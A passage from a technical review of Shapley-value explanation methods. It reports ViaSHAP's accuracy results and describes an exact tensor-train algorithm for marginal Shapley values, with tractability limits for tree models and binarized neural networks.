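ViaSHAP's values were often close to the paper's KernelSHAP reference values. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its nonlinear functions instead of using a fixed one such as ReLU. Without a final sigmoid or softmax, its rank correlation with the reference values ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. Its $R^2$, which also reflects errors in size, ranged from 0.33 to nearly 1.

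Raising $\beta$ made the values more accurate and had little effect on predictions, until very large settings prevented the network from learning. Some of this improvement may occur because the penalty pushes the network towards an additive function, whose Shapley values are easier to learn.

Predictive accuracy did not generally fall. The Kolmogorov–Arnold version had the best average rank by AUC among seven methods, although its advantage over two leading tree-based methods was not statistically significant. It also predicted significantly better than the same network without the penalty. Versions with ordinary ReLU layers did worse than all the other methods.

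These results apply to a single baseline, the mean input. Training ViaSHAP on marginal values with 128 background samples lowered the AUC on 13 of 14 datasets. $R^2$ was negative on 11 of them, so giving every feature the average Shapley value would have been more accurate.

### Tensor networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, also from 2025, gives an exact method for computing marginal Shapley values. A model with discrete inputs can be written as a large table, with one output for each combination of feature values. A tensor network stores such a table as smaller tables that are multiplied together. The simplest arrangement is a tensor train, where the small tables form a chain, one per feature. Each feature's value selects a matrix from that feature's table, and the product of the selected matrices is the output.

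The chain makes it possible to sum over all coalitions without listing them. Consider the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number and the output is $g_1(x_1)\,g_2(x_2)\cdots g_n(x_n)$. In each coalition, feature $i$ contributes either $g_i(x_i)$ or $g_i(x'_i)$, so the sum of the outputs over all $2^n$ coalitions is

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \big(g_i(x_i) + g_i(x'_i)\big).$$

When there are 20 features, 20 additions and 19 multiplications replace about a million evaluations. The same step works for matrices, because matrix multiplication also distributes over addition. The Shapley formula weights coalitions by size, so the method adds a second chain that counts the features present. A third chain can represent the background distribution, which may be a set of real data points or a model with dependent features.

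The resulting algorithm computes exact marginal Shapley values for tensor trains in polynomial time, and parallel processors can speed it up greatly. It also works for decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models, which can be converted efficiently to tensor trains. Computing these values is again #P-hard for tensor networks with an arbitrary arrangement of tables.

Binarized neural networks can also be converted to tensor trains, but the size of the tensor train depends on the network's width. The conversion takes time proportional to $R^W$, multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of features, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the threshold that determines how many inputs a unit needs in order to switch on. With $R = 10$, $R^W$ is $10^5$ for a width of 5 and $10^{20}$ for a width of 20. Shapley values are therefore tractable for deep networks if they are narrow, but the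 problem is hard for wide networks even with one hidden layer. The main text proves these results but reports no prediction accuracies, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a network would lose by being narrow enough for the conversion to be tractable.
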